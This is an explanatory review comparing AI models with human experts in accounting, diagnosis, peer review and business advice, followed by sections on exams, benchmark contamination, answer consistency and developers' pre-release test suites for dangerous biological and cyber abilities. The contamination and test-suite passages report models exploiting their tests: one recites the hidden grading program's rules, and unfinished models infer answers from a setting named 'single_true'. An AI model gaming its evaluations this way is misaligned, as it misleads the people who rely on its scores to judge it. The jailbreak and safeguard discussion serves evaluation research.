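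The recorded outcomes may be partly at fault. Trainees reported them themselves, and someone on a teaching placement can't be sure an improvement will last. "Long-term success" was also the most common outcome in the full collection, at about 45%, so a test-taker who always chose it would have done roughly as well as the weakest model.

The study also provides little evidence about today's leading models. Štefánik and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights and fewer than 100 billion parameters, partly because schools could run them without sending pupils' data elsewhere. The best of these, Qwen-3-30B, scored higher than the least accurate expert and about six points below the most accurate one. With 310 cases, each score has a margin of error of more than five points.

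### Difficult diagnoses

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was tested on cases that doctors had already solved. Its answers were graded against the diagnoses published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the treating doctors had reached with access to the full record. Grading still required deciding whether a differently worded answer named the same disease. In the 2025 version, a language model did this using a rubric that physicians had written.

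Access to textbooks and internet searches explains most of the rise in the physicians' score between Microsoft's two studies. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that in the October 2026 version, physicians were right in 22% of cases without these resources, about the same as in 2025, and in 36% with them. Microsoft's system was right in 83%, 47 points above the physicians' higher score.

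Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, adds that the physicians worked alone and the study included no specialists or medical teams. The result therefore shows that the system outperforms a general physician with a library, but not how it compares with a hospital where physicians can consult a specialist such as a haematologist.

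The system uses one model to play five doctors. According to 字母榜, one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, one chooses up to three tests per round, one argues against the others' current view, one watches the cost, and one checks the reasoning for contradictions. One patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. The panel took into account that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

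The roles may matter because models can settle on an answer too early. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which models were good at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Still, Сизов reports that much of the improvement in Microsoft's results came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added a further gain. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

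On records of more ordinary patients, from American emergency departments, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%, according to 박. Its lead was 33 points, compared with 47 points on rare cases, presumably because general physicians know emergency cases better. In a separate study in *Science*, OpenAI's much older o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of emergency cases at an early stage, and also did better than physicians (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*). Both studies used real cases, but the models worked from written records. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

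### Reviewing research papers

A research paper has no published correct review to compare others with, so researchers usually ask someone which of two reviews is better. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used a language model for most of these comparisons.

The study used a demanding human baseline of 134 reviews, of 124 papers, from 2019 to 2026. The reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read academics' draft papers in full and suggest improvements. In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web access, which it used for about 12 searches per review.

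OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews. Models that judge pairs of answers can be swayed by which one comes first, so GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. If it had chosen at random, about half of the pairs would have had no winner. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review written with web access won 132 pairs, the human review won none, and two had no winner. According to a chart by King and Worthington, the AI review also ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs on each separate topic, such as methods or figures.

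Choosing a judge from a different company prevents a model from favouring its own work, but models may also rate AI-written text more highly in general, so human opinions are important. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing who had written which, and preferred the AI's in 26 of 30 judgements. The sample is small, but this result would be surprising if editors generally preferred human reviews.

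The editors had not read the papers, however, and neither had GPT-5.5 when it made its overall ranking. A reader who hasn't seen a paper can tell whether a criticism is clear and specific, but may not notice that it is false. The editors' preferences have the same weakness as those of the law professors who compared answers to students' questions. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 later repeated the comparison with the full paper and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

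A separate audit of errors is more informative than any of these preferences. It checked individual claims in the reviews against the papers and counted a claim as wrong if the paper contradicted it. Errors were found in 152 of 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (about 16%) and 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims by the AI without web access (about 5%). Smooth prose can't explain that difference. However, the audit favours careful reading over outside knowledge, because a claim that nobody could verify from the paper didn't count as an error.

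King and Worthington acknowledge two other studies from 2026 that reached opposite conclusions. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written, and they scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The three studies differ in their models, papers and ways of judging, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

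None of this shows that AI reviews lead to better papers, because the Harvard study didn't follow what authors did with the advice. Improvement in the papers would be a better gold standard than a judge's preference. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a limited demonstration that AI can help authors improve their papers, and argues that an accountable editor still has to decide what to publish. King and Worthington also help to run rapidPeer, though their result is unfavourable to the people it pays.

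### Executive decisions and office work

Experts beat models most clearly in business advice. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions based on real cases in European finance, marketing, business and product management. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain. Two experts marked every answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning, and ranked the answers without knowing who had written them. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist.

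In the August 2026 results, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 51.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 34.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large did worse. The human answers had a solve rate of 92.4%, but covered only 33 of the questions.

The experts who wrote those human answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so, like Professor Marsh, they were marked against their own answer key. Unsurprisingly, they met 94.9% of the criteria, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5. On the general scores, which depended less on the checklists, the human answers averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14. Most of the experts' lead therefore comes from the checklists, which favoured them.

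The choice of questions also worked against the models. The question writers had to revise each question or checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the criteria, which took about 30 attempts on average. After so many attempts, some checklists may include points that only their writer would think of.

The rankings provide better evidence for the experts. The marking experts ranked the human answer above all six models' answers in 74% of cases, though an executive who hadn't written the checklist might do worse. The markers also disagreed a lot. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of only 0.34, which means that two markers put a random pair of answers in the same order about two-thirds of the time. That is enough agreement to separate strong models from weak ones over 413 questions, but one marker's verdict on a single answer isn't very reliable.

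GDPval avoids some of these problems because the professionals who compare the finished work have not written a checklist for it. In its first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%. Both models are old by now, so current ones probably score higher.

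GDPval and EuroExec both test professional work, but their results point in opposite directions. This may be because the tasks differ, since a spreadsheet with full instructions requires less judgement than advice on how to handle a German works council, but it could also be because the marking differs. To find out which matters more, Arnal and colleagues could ask executives who have never seen the checklists to answer the same questions.

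### Which tasks favour models and which favour experts

Five of the comparisons report scores that can go side by side:

| Task | Date | What decided who was right | Experts | Best model or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end accounts | October 2026 | Correct figures | 37% | 100% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Difficult diagnoses | October 2026 | Published diagnosis | 36% | 83% (MAI-DxO) |
| Results of experiments | April 2026 | Published result | About 20% | 26% (best of 15) |
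| Classroom incidents | September 2026 | Trainee's account | 57–64% | 58% (Qwen-3-30B) |
| Business advice | August 2026 | Experts' checklists and scores | 92% | 57% (Fable 5) |

Models outperform experts by the most when the files or the published literature contain everything needed and the difficulty is finding and combining it without error. The number that an accountant overlooked was in the files. Medical textbooks explain how a gastric bypass and a diet without fruit can lead to scurvy and bleeding gums, but few general physicians have seen a case. The audit of peer reviews also fits this pattern, because the human reviewers' errors were claims that the paper under review contradicted.

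Models' and experts' scores are much closer where the material doesn't contain the answer. Careful reading can't show how an untried experiment will turn out or whether a disruptive pupil will respond to a quiet talk. In SciPredict, experts were better than models at knowing when a prediction was worth making, which average scores don't measure.

Experts may also do better when a good answer depends on things that practitioners know but rarely write down. EuroExec is some evidence for this, but the winning experts had written the checklists used to judge the answers, and knowing them could explain much of the gap. The Harvard study has a similar problem, because an AI judge preferred the AI's reviews. It is suspicious that these two studies produced the most one-sided results on open-ended work. The former editors support the Harvard result, but EuroExec has no comparable check.

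The age of the models also affects the pattern. The models that roughly tied with experts on experiments and classroom incidents were older or smaller than the one that beat the accountants. In 2024, this table would have shown people ahead in accounting, because GPT-4o scored almost nothing on it. Some of the close results may also soon be out of date.

Some results may hardly change with newer models, because some outcomes depend on facts that the test leaves out. For example, if a pupil's reaction depended on a quarrel at home that the trainee never heard about, neither a newer model nor a better teacher will predict it from the trainee's account.

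## What passing an exam shows about a model

The accountants and doctors in these comparisons had all passed professional exams, and models now pass such exams easily. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues gave 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, to 15 combinations of language model and settings (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*). All 15 scored between 78.3% and 96.9%, above the pass mark of about 60%, but no hospital would let all 15 start treating patients. A hospital can infer much more about a medical graduate from the same pass.

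### Why a short exam works for people

A medical exam question on the dose of adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction tests whether a graduate knows the dose, but not whether they would notice that the patient in the next bed has turned grey, or call a senior colleague when a case is beyond their ability. Examiners can leave this out because nearly everyone who sits the exam has spent years on wards under supervision and has a lifetime's experience of other people. Human candidates who have memorised pharmacology but never met a patient are too rare to worry about, but a language model is in that position.

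Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give another reason why a few questions are enough for people: they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who gets this wrong may think the middle line has eight, or that any three short lines will do. A teacher can rule out both mistakes by showing a student one real haiku and one poem of each wrong kind, and asking which are haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the idea in a human way can answer all of them correctly.

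An exam designed for people can test a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. To test whether they do, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it. They also misjudged more than a quarter of the examples they were shown, where guessing would have got half wrong. The researchers assume that a person who can define a haiku can also recognise one, although some students can recite definitions that they can't use.

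Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap more recently, but not on every set of stories. On one set, a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second set, the largest gap was 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at applying the knowledge than at recognising mental states. Success at one kind of question therefore doesn't reliably predict success at the other.

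### Construct validity and the bar exam

A test can have construct validity for people but not for models, meaning it measures the intended ability only in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that comparing the two requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score. A model that has memorised the answers breaks this condition because it can score 100% with very little ability.

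*Measuring what Matters* lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass before they can practise, shows what each involves:

| Kind of validity | What it asks | The bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of the ability? | Yes, it consists of legal problems |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts? | It leaves out interviewing clients and negotiating |
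| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the ability? | GPT-4 did much better on multiple choice than on essays |
| Discriminant | Are scores independent of other things? | Not if a model can remember published questions |
| Criterion | Do scores predict the results that matter? | Someone would have to follow lawyers' clients to find out |

GPT-4's bar exam result is the best-known exam pass by a model. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which put it in about the top 10% of candidates. Many US states use this exam, and half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for written work.

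Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked which candidates it had beaten. The 90th percentile matches figures from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The same score looks less impressive against other groups:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
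| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve around 287.6, the average for first-time takers. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above that average, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

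Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable because the lawyers who marked the essays compared them with published good answers instead of using the official rubric, had no reported training as bar examiners, and at first knew which essays were GPT-4's. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile.

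This dispute is now mostly of historical interest. Descrybe's announcement *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports a March 2026 test in which ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 multiple-choice bar questions right. Descrybe sells a rival product, so it has no reason to overstate their scores.

Written law exams are no longer an obvious weakness for language models either. Law professors at the University of Maryland gave GPT-5.5 their final exams and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that the model got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. An older model, o3, had done about as well a year earlier.

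### When the model has seen the questions

Old exam questions are easy to find online, often with their answers, so they can end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found evidence of this in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. One even reproduced a typing error, "examble".

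ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 35% of GPQA, a much harder science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited nothing from either. Counting every recited item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it also remembers. The published figures allow a rough check. ERNIE scored 98.6% on OpenBookQA as a whole, and the adjustment cut this to 14.2%. It had recited all but 14.6% of the items, so it must have answered about 97% of the rest correctly (14.2/14.6). On a set of school maths problems, the same calculation gives about 87% for the items it didn't recite, compared with 91% overall. ERNIE may be good at these questions even without memorising them, or it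 may have memorised more than it recited, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same study tested finished models on practical coding tasks. When the tasks had slightly different requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, but other evidence suggests memorisation. The instructions for one task, writing a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, didn't specify a range for each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi gave the exact ranges that the hidden marking program used. While solving 63 tasks, it mentioned apparent hidden rules on nine, and its predecessor did so on one.

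Researchers can't examine the training data of most leading models, so they look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one wrong option in each question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply its wording. A model is unlikely to reproduce the exact words of a wrong answer unless it was trained on the question. All three models succeeded at this more often on older public tests than on newly written ones.

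Methods for detecting contamination produce both false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models can complete passages they never trained on, and that a little extra training can hide contamination.

The simplest way to keep memorised answers from inflating a model's score is to use a new exam. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four models with downloadable weights on Spain's exam for doctors entering specialist training. All four did slightly better on the 2025 exam, which was probably not in their training data, than on the older ones. The 2025 exam may have been easier, but if the models had mostly been reproducing memorised answers, their scores should have fallen sharply.

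### Different wording, and questions with no answer

A doctor who knows the treatment for a condition still knows it when an examiner rewords the question, but a model may change many of its answers with little effect on its exam score. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording questions about breast scans changed many of the models' answers but had little effect on how many were right. One model, InternVL, changed 38% of its answers about breast density, while its accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Most of the changes in the study were from one wrong option to another, which an exam score would not show.

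Replacing a question's answer options can cause more errors than reordering them. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on 87 questions altered in several ways. Reordering the options produced four errors for GPT and five for Gemini. Replacing all the options with irrelevant ones and adding "none of the above" produced 12 errors for GPT and eight for Gemini. The models had already answered the original questions correctly, so a few of these errors may be ordinary variation between attempts.

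Some reports of this weakness are less convincing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports that six older models lost an average of 7 points when questions referred to things indirectly. But one of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original four-option questions, where guessing would average 25%. That is implausibly low for such a capable model and suggests a fault in the marking.

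Changing the language is a stronger test than changing the wording. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, gave five models the same 180 medical cases in English and French. Four did worse in French, by 0.4 to 0.9 points on an 18-point scale. The strongest, o3, did equally well in both, with nearly full marks. This weakness may therefore be disappearing as models improve, but scores that high leave little room for a difference to show.

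Exam questions also nearly always have an answer, but problems at work sometimes don't. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether models notice this by pairing solvable engineering problems with flawed versions that had no valid solution. In one run, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of 30 flawed problems and gave confident solutions to the other seven. It rejected 26 and 29 in two other runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28 or 29 each time. Current leading models therefore usually notice when a problem is impossible, but the number they miss can vary between runs.

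### Asking the same question twice

People usually sit an exam once, and examiners assume that a candidate who knows an answer today will know it tomorrow. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models 226 questions about changes in land, based on satellite data, three times each:

| Model | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Right once or twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 6% |
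| GPT-6 Sol | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 44% |

Inconsistency is now a small problem on this test for the best models but a large one for cheaper models. A company that reads about a leading model's exam score and then buys a smaller, cheaper model could get a much less dependable product.

When a strong model gets a question wrong, it tends to get it wrong every time. Opus 5.5 got 20 questions wrong in all three attempts and was inconsistent on only 13, so asking the same questions again would not have exposed most of the ones it had trouble with.

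*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. If p is a model's success rate on a task over several attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A model that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. One that succeeds four times out of five on every task has the same 80% accuracy but a consistency of only 0.36. The study found that across 15 models released over two years, reliability, which includes consistency, improved much less than accuracy. It tested agents on tasks with many steps, where small variations have more chances to cause a failure than in a single exam answer.

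The confidence that models report is also a poor guide to which of their exam answers are wrong. The four models tested on the Spanish exam reported average confidence of 91% to 99%, but only 62% to 76% of their answers were right. Freyer and colleagues separately tested 13 systems designed to pick an option and give a probability. Depending on the system, 2% to 13% of the answers given at least a 90% chance of being right were wrong.

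### From answering questions to helping people

An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but a worried person may not know which facts are relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

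The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a web search. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
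| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without one | Just under half | No significant difference from people using a model |

The models could name the right condition, but most people using them didn't. Part of the problem was that a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations, often because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving too little information.

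The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were right, and users were barely better than chance at choosing among them. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers selected MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, didn't predict the failures much better. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

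Choosing the right course of action matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the models did not significantly help or harm people in making that choice. The participants were also not really ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it either more carefully or less carefully than a healthy participant would.

The three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer ones would help users more. Higher exam scores alone can't settle this. The old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so better medical knowledge could add at most five points, while about 60 points were lost in conversation. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as Microsoft's diagnostic system does, might recover some of those 60 points, but confirming that would take another trial with real users.

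### The case for taking exam scores seriously

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that a single factor, closely related to model size, dominates the differences between their scores. A buyer who knows only that one model scored 95% on a medical exam and another scored 65% should expect the first to be better at other medical tasks.

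Exam scores can help a buyer rank models, but they don't show how well any of them does the job. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam, and their users make the right decision 30%, 35% and 40% of the time. The exam ranks the models correctly, but users of the best one still make the wrong decision 60% of the time.

Leading models also do well on work that looks nothing like an exam, such as the month-end accounts on which Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 78.7% on 100 tasks typical of a junior lawyer at a large firm. This is much better evidence that a model is useful to a law firm than a bar exam pass. The exam can't replace these tasks, because o3, which was already getting A+s in law exams in 2025, scored only five points lower than the newest model.

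Human exams have many of the same faults. Martínez points out that the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't test the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. Balepur and colleagues cite research in which students chose the right option but showed, when they had to write their own answers, that they didn't fully understand the subject. If such exams are good enough for people, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model.

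But examiners accept these faults in people partly because testing them on the job is impractical. A hospital can't watch a graduate handle 1,000 emergency admissions before hiring them, but it can run a model on the records of 1,000 past admissions in an afternoon, so it has less reason to rely on an exam when judging a model. Multiple-choice exams are also a poor sample of what people ask models to do. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of requests to ChatGPT involve evaluating or comparing answers, the skill that such exams mostly test.

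### What a licence adds

An exam pass is only one part of a professional licence. A licence also identifies a person who has legal duties and whom a regulator can discipline or remove.

A model's exam pass may not hold under different instructions or settings, which can change how the model behaves. GPT-4 got 71% of the multiple-choice bar questions right with a simple request and 80% when the instructions included worked examples. A developer can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the pass may not apply to what customers use the following month, and someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

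A lawyer who gives reckless advice risks losing their livelihood, which gives them a reason to check a doubtful point before answering. A model has no livelihood to lose, and although its developer may face lawsuits and lost customers, the developer doesn't see each answer before the user does. Clients can also report a lawyer to a professional body independent of the law firm, whereas complaints about a chatbot's advice often go to the company that sells it.

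Removal is the one area where models can have an advantage. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model from its own service within hours, while a case against a doctor may take months. But the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Safety rules for machines may be a better guide to testing language models than professional licences. Rabanser and colleagues report that American aviation regulators require critical flight software to behave the same way every time, and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. These rules cover how often a system fails and how bad the consequences are, which an average exam score does not measure.

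For now, the usual safeguard is to have a licensed professional take responsibility for what a model produces. That person has professional duties and can be disciplined for breaching them, but their involvement doesn't guarantee better decisions. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

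## Test suites before release

Before a hospital or law firm can try a model, its developer has judged it fit to release, based partly on a test suite. A test suite is a fixed collection of tests that developers run before a release or after a change. Most leading developers publish the results in a report called a system card. Two examples from September 2026 are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

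### What developers test

Some of the tests, called ability benchmarks, measure how well a model does useful work. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Long answers tend to meet more of a rubric's criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score by about 3.5 points. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up its HealthBench runs incorrectly.

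Other tests check for harmful or false answers. OpenAI builds many of them from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so models fail these tests far more often than they do in ordinary use. It also checks that a model still answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. To test for false answers, it reuses conversations in which users reported a factual error, and checks whether the new model repeats that error or makes another. Anthropic asks factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 attempted more of these questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its overall score hardly changed.

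Regression tests check whether a model still succeeds where it did before. For example, OpenAI repeats jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. A model might learn to resist only the tricks used in its training, so half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed sets of jailbreaks come from an attacking program that was not used in that training.

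Developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or speeding up AI research. A high score on these tests is a warning. Developers often remove some safeguards first, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

### From virology questions to a release decision

OpenAI's tests for biological risks show how a suite of single items leads to a decision. The company's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of danger. A model reaches the High level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat or could do all the work without people.

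OpenAI believes a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so its four tests for the High level focus on practical laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. The first has 322 items from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed the items, each of which describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns the mark only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

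This all-or-nothing rule makes everyone's scores look low. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently, gets only about 23% of items right (0.78⁶), close to the expert virologists' average of 22%. At 91% per statement, the score rises to about 57%, close to Astra's. Astra scored two and a half times as high as the average expert, but its lead on single statements may be only about 13 points.

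| Test | Items | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so it counts refusals as right answers to get an upper limit on what the model knows. Astra's unadjusted score of 63.3%, equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, is below the third threshold. Counting its 16 refusals as right raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%, which is above the threshold. SecureBio prefers to leave refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold.

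Because Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, OpenAI treats it as High. The company can release a model with that rating, but only with safeguards. For biology, these include training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous exchanges and banning users. OpenAI reasons that a novice would need help with many steps, so one harmful answer getting through would be of limited use. An internal advisory group reviews a report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

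In the tests for the Critical level, the model must predict unpublished laboratory results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below all four thresholds. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, so those three reflect opinions about what would be worrying, not measurements of what people can do.

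OpenAI also explains why it is retiring an older test from this group. The model had to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, but it wasn't told that only one does. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a setting whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0%, below the 20% expected from picking one protein at random, so its score is hard to interpret as a measure of biological skill.

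A model can be released even if it is rated Critical. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it after encrypting stored copies of the model, pausing internal work that didn't meet its new security rules, and setting up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task.

### An expert's score as a warning line

The 31% threshold for virology comes from 36 virologists who took the test. They averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that score up to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Anthropic uses the same test but counts a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average. A model that scored 27% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the difference no longer matters for leading models.

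A threshold of this kind is easy to understand, but it depends on the people whose scores set it. According to SecureBio, experts often answered only some of the items, which makes each person's score less certain. If every virologist had a 22% chance of getting each item right and answered 20 items, the 80th percentile would still be about 30% by luck alone. The apparent skill of the better experts may therefore be partly chance, though Astra's score is far too high for this to change the conclusion.

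Suppose that well-prepared experts would score 45% on a test, but the experts in the baseline rushed and scored 31%. A model then scores 38%. If the test measures dangerous abilities, beating the baseline raises a false alarm, and the developer may needlessly block questions from vaccine researchers. If the test measures medical advice and the baseline is the pass mark, the same model passes even though a careful doctor would do better. The claim that it "outperforms doctors" then falsely reassures patients.

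A baseline can also be too demanding for a test of dangerous capabilities. The 80% threshold in OpenAI's third test comes from scoring the most common expert answer to each question. Answers chosen this way are usually more accurate than a typical expert's, so a model could help a novice as much as a typical expert would and still score below the threshold.

The model and the experts need to take the same version of the test. In 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 model on an easier form of the virology test, with one right answer per question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on it. On the harder form, which the experts had taken, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

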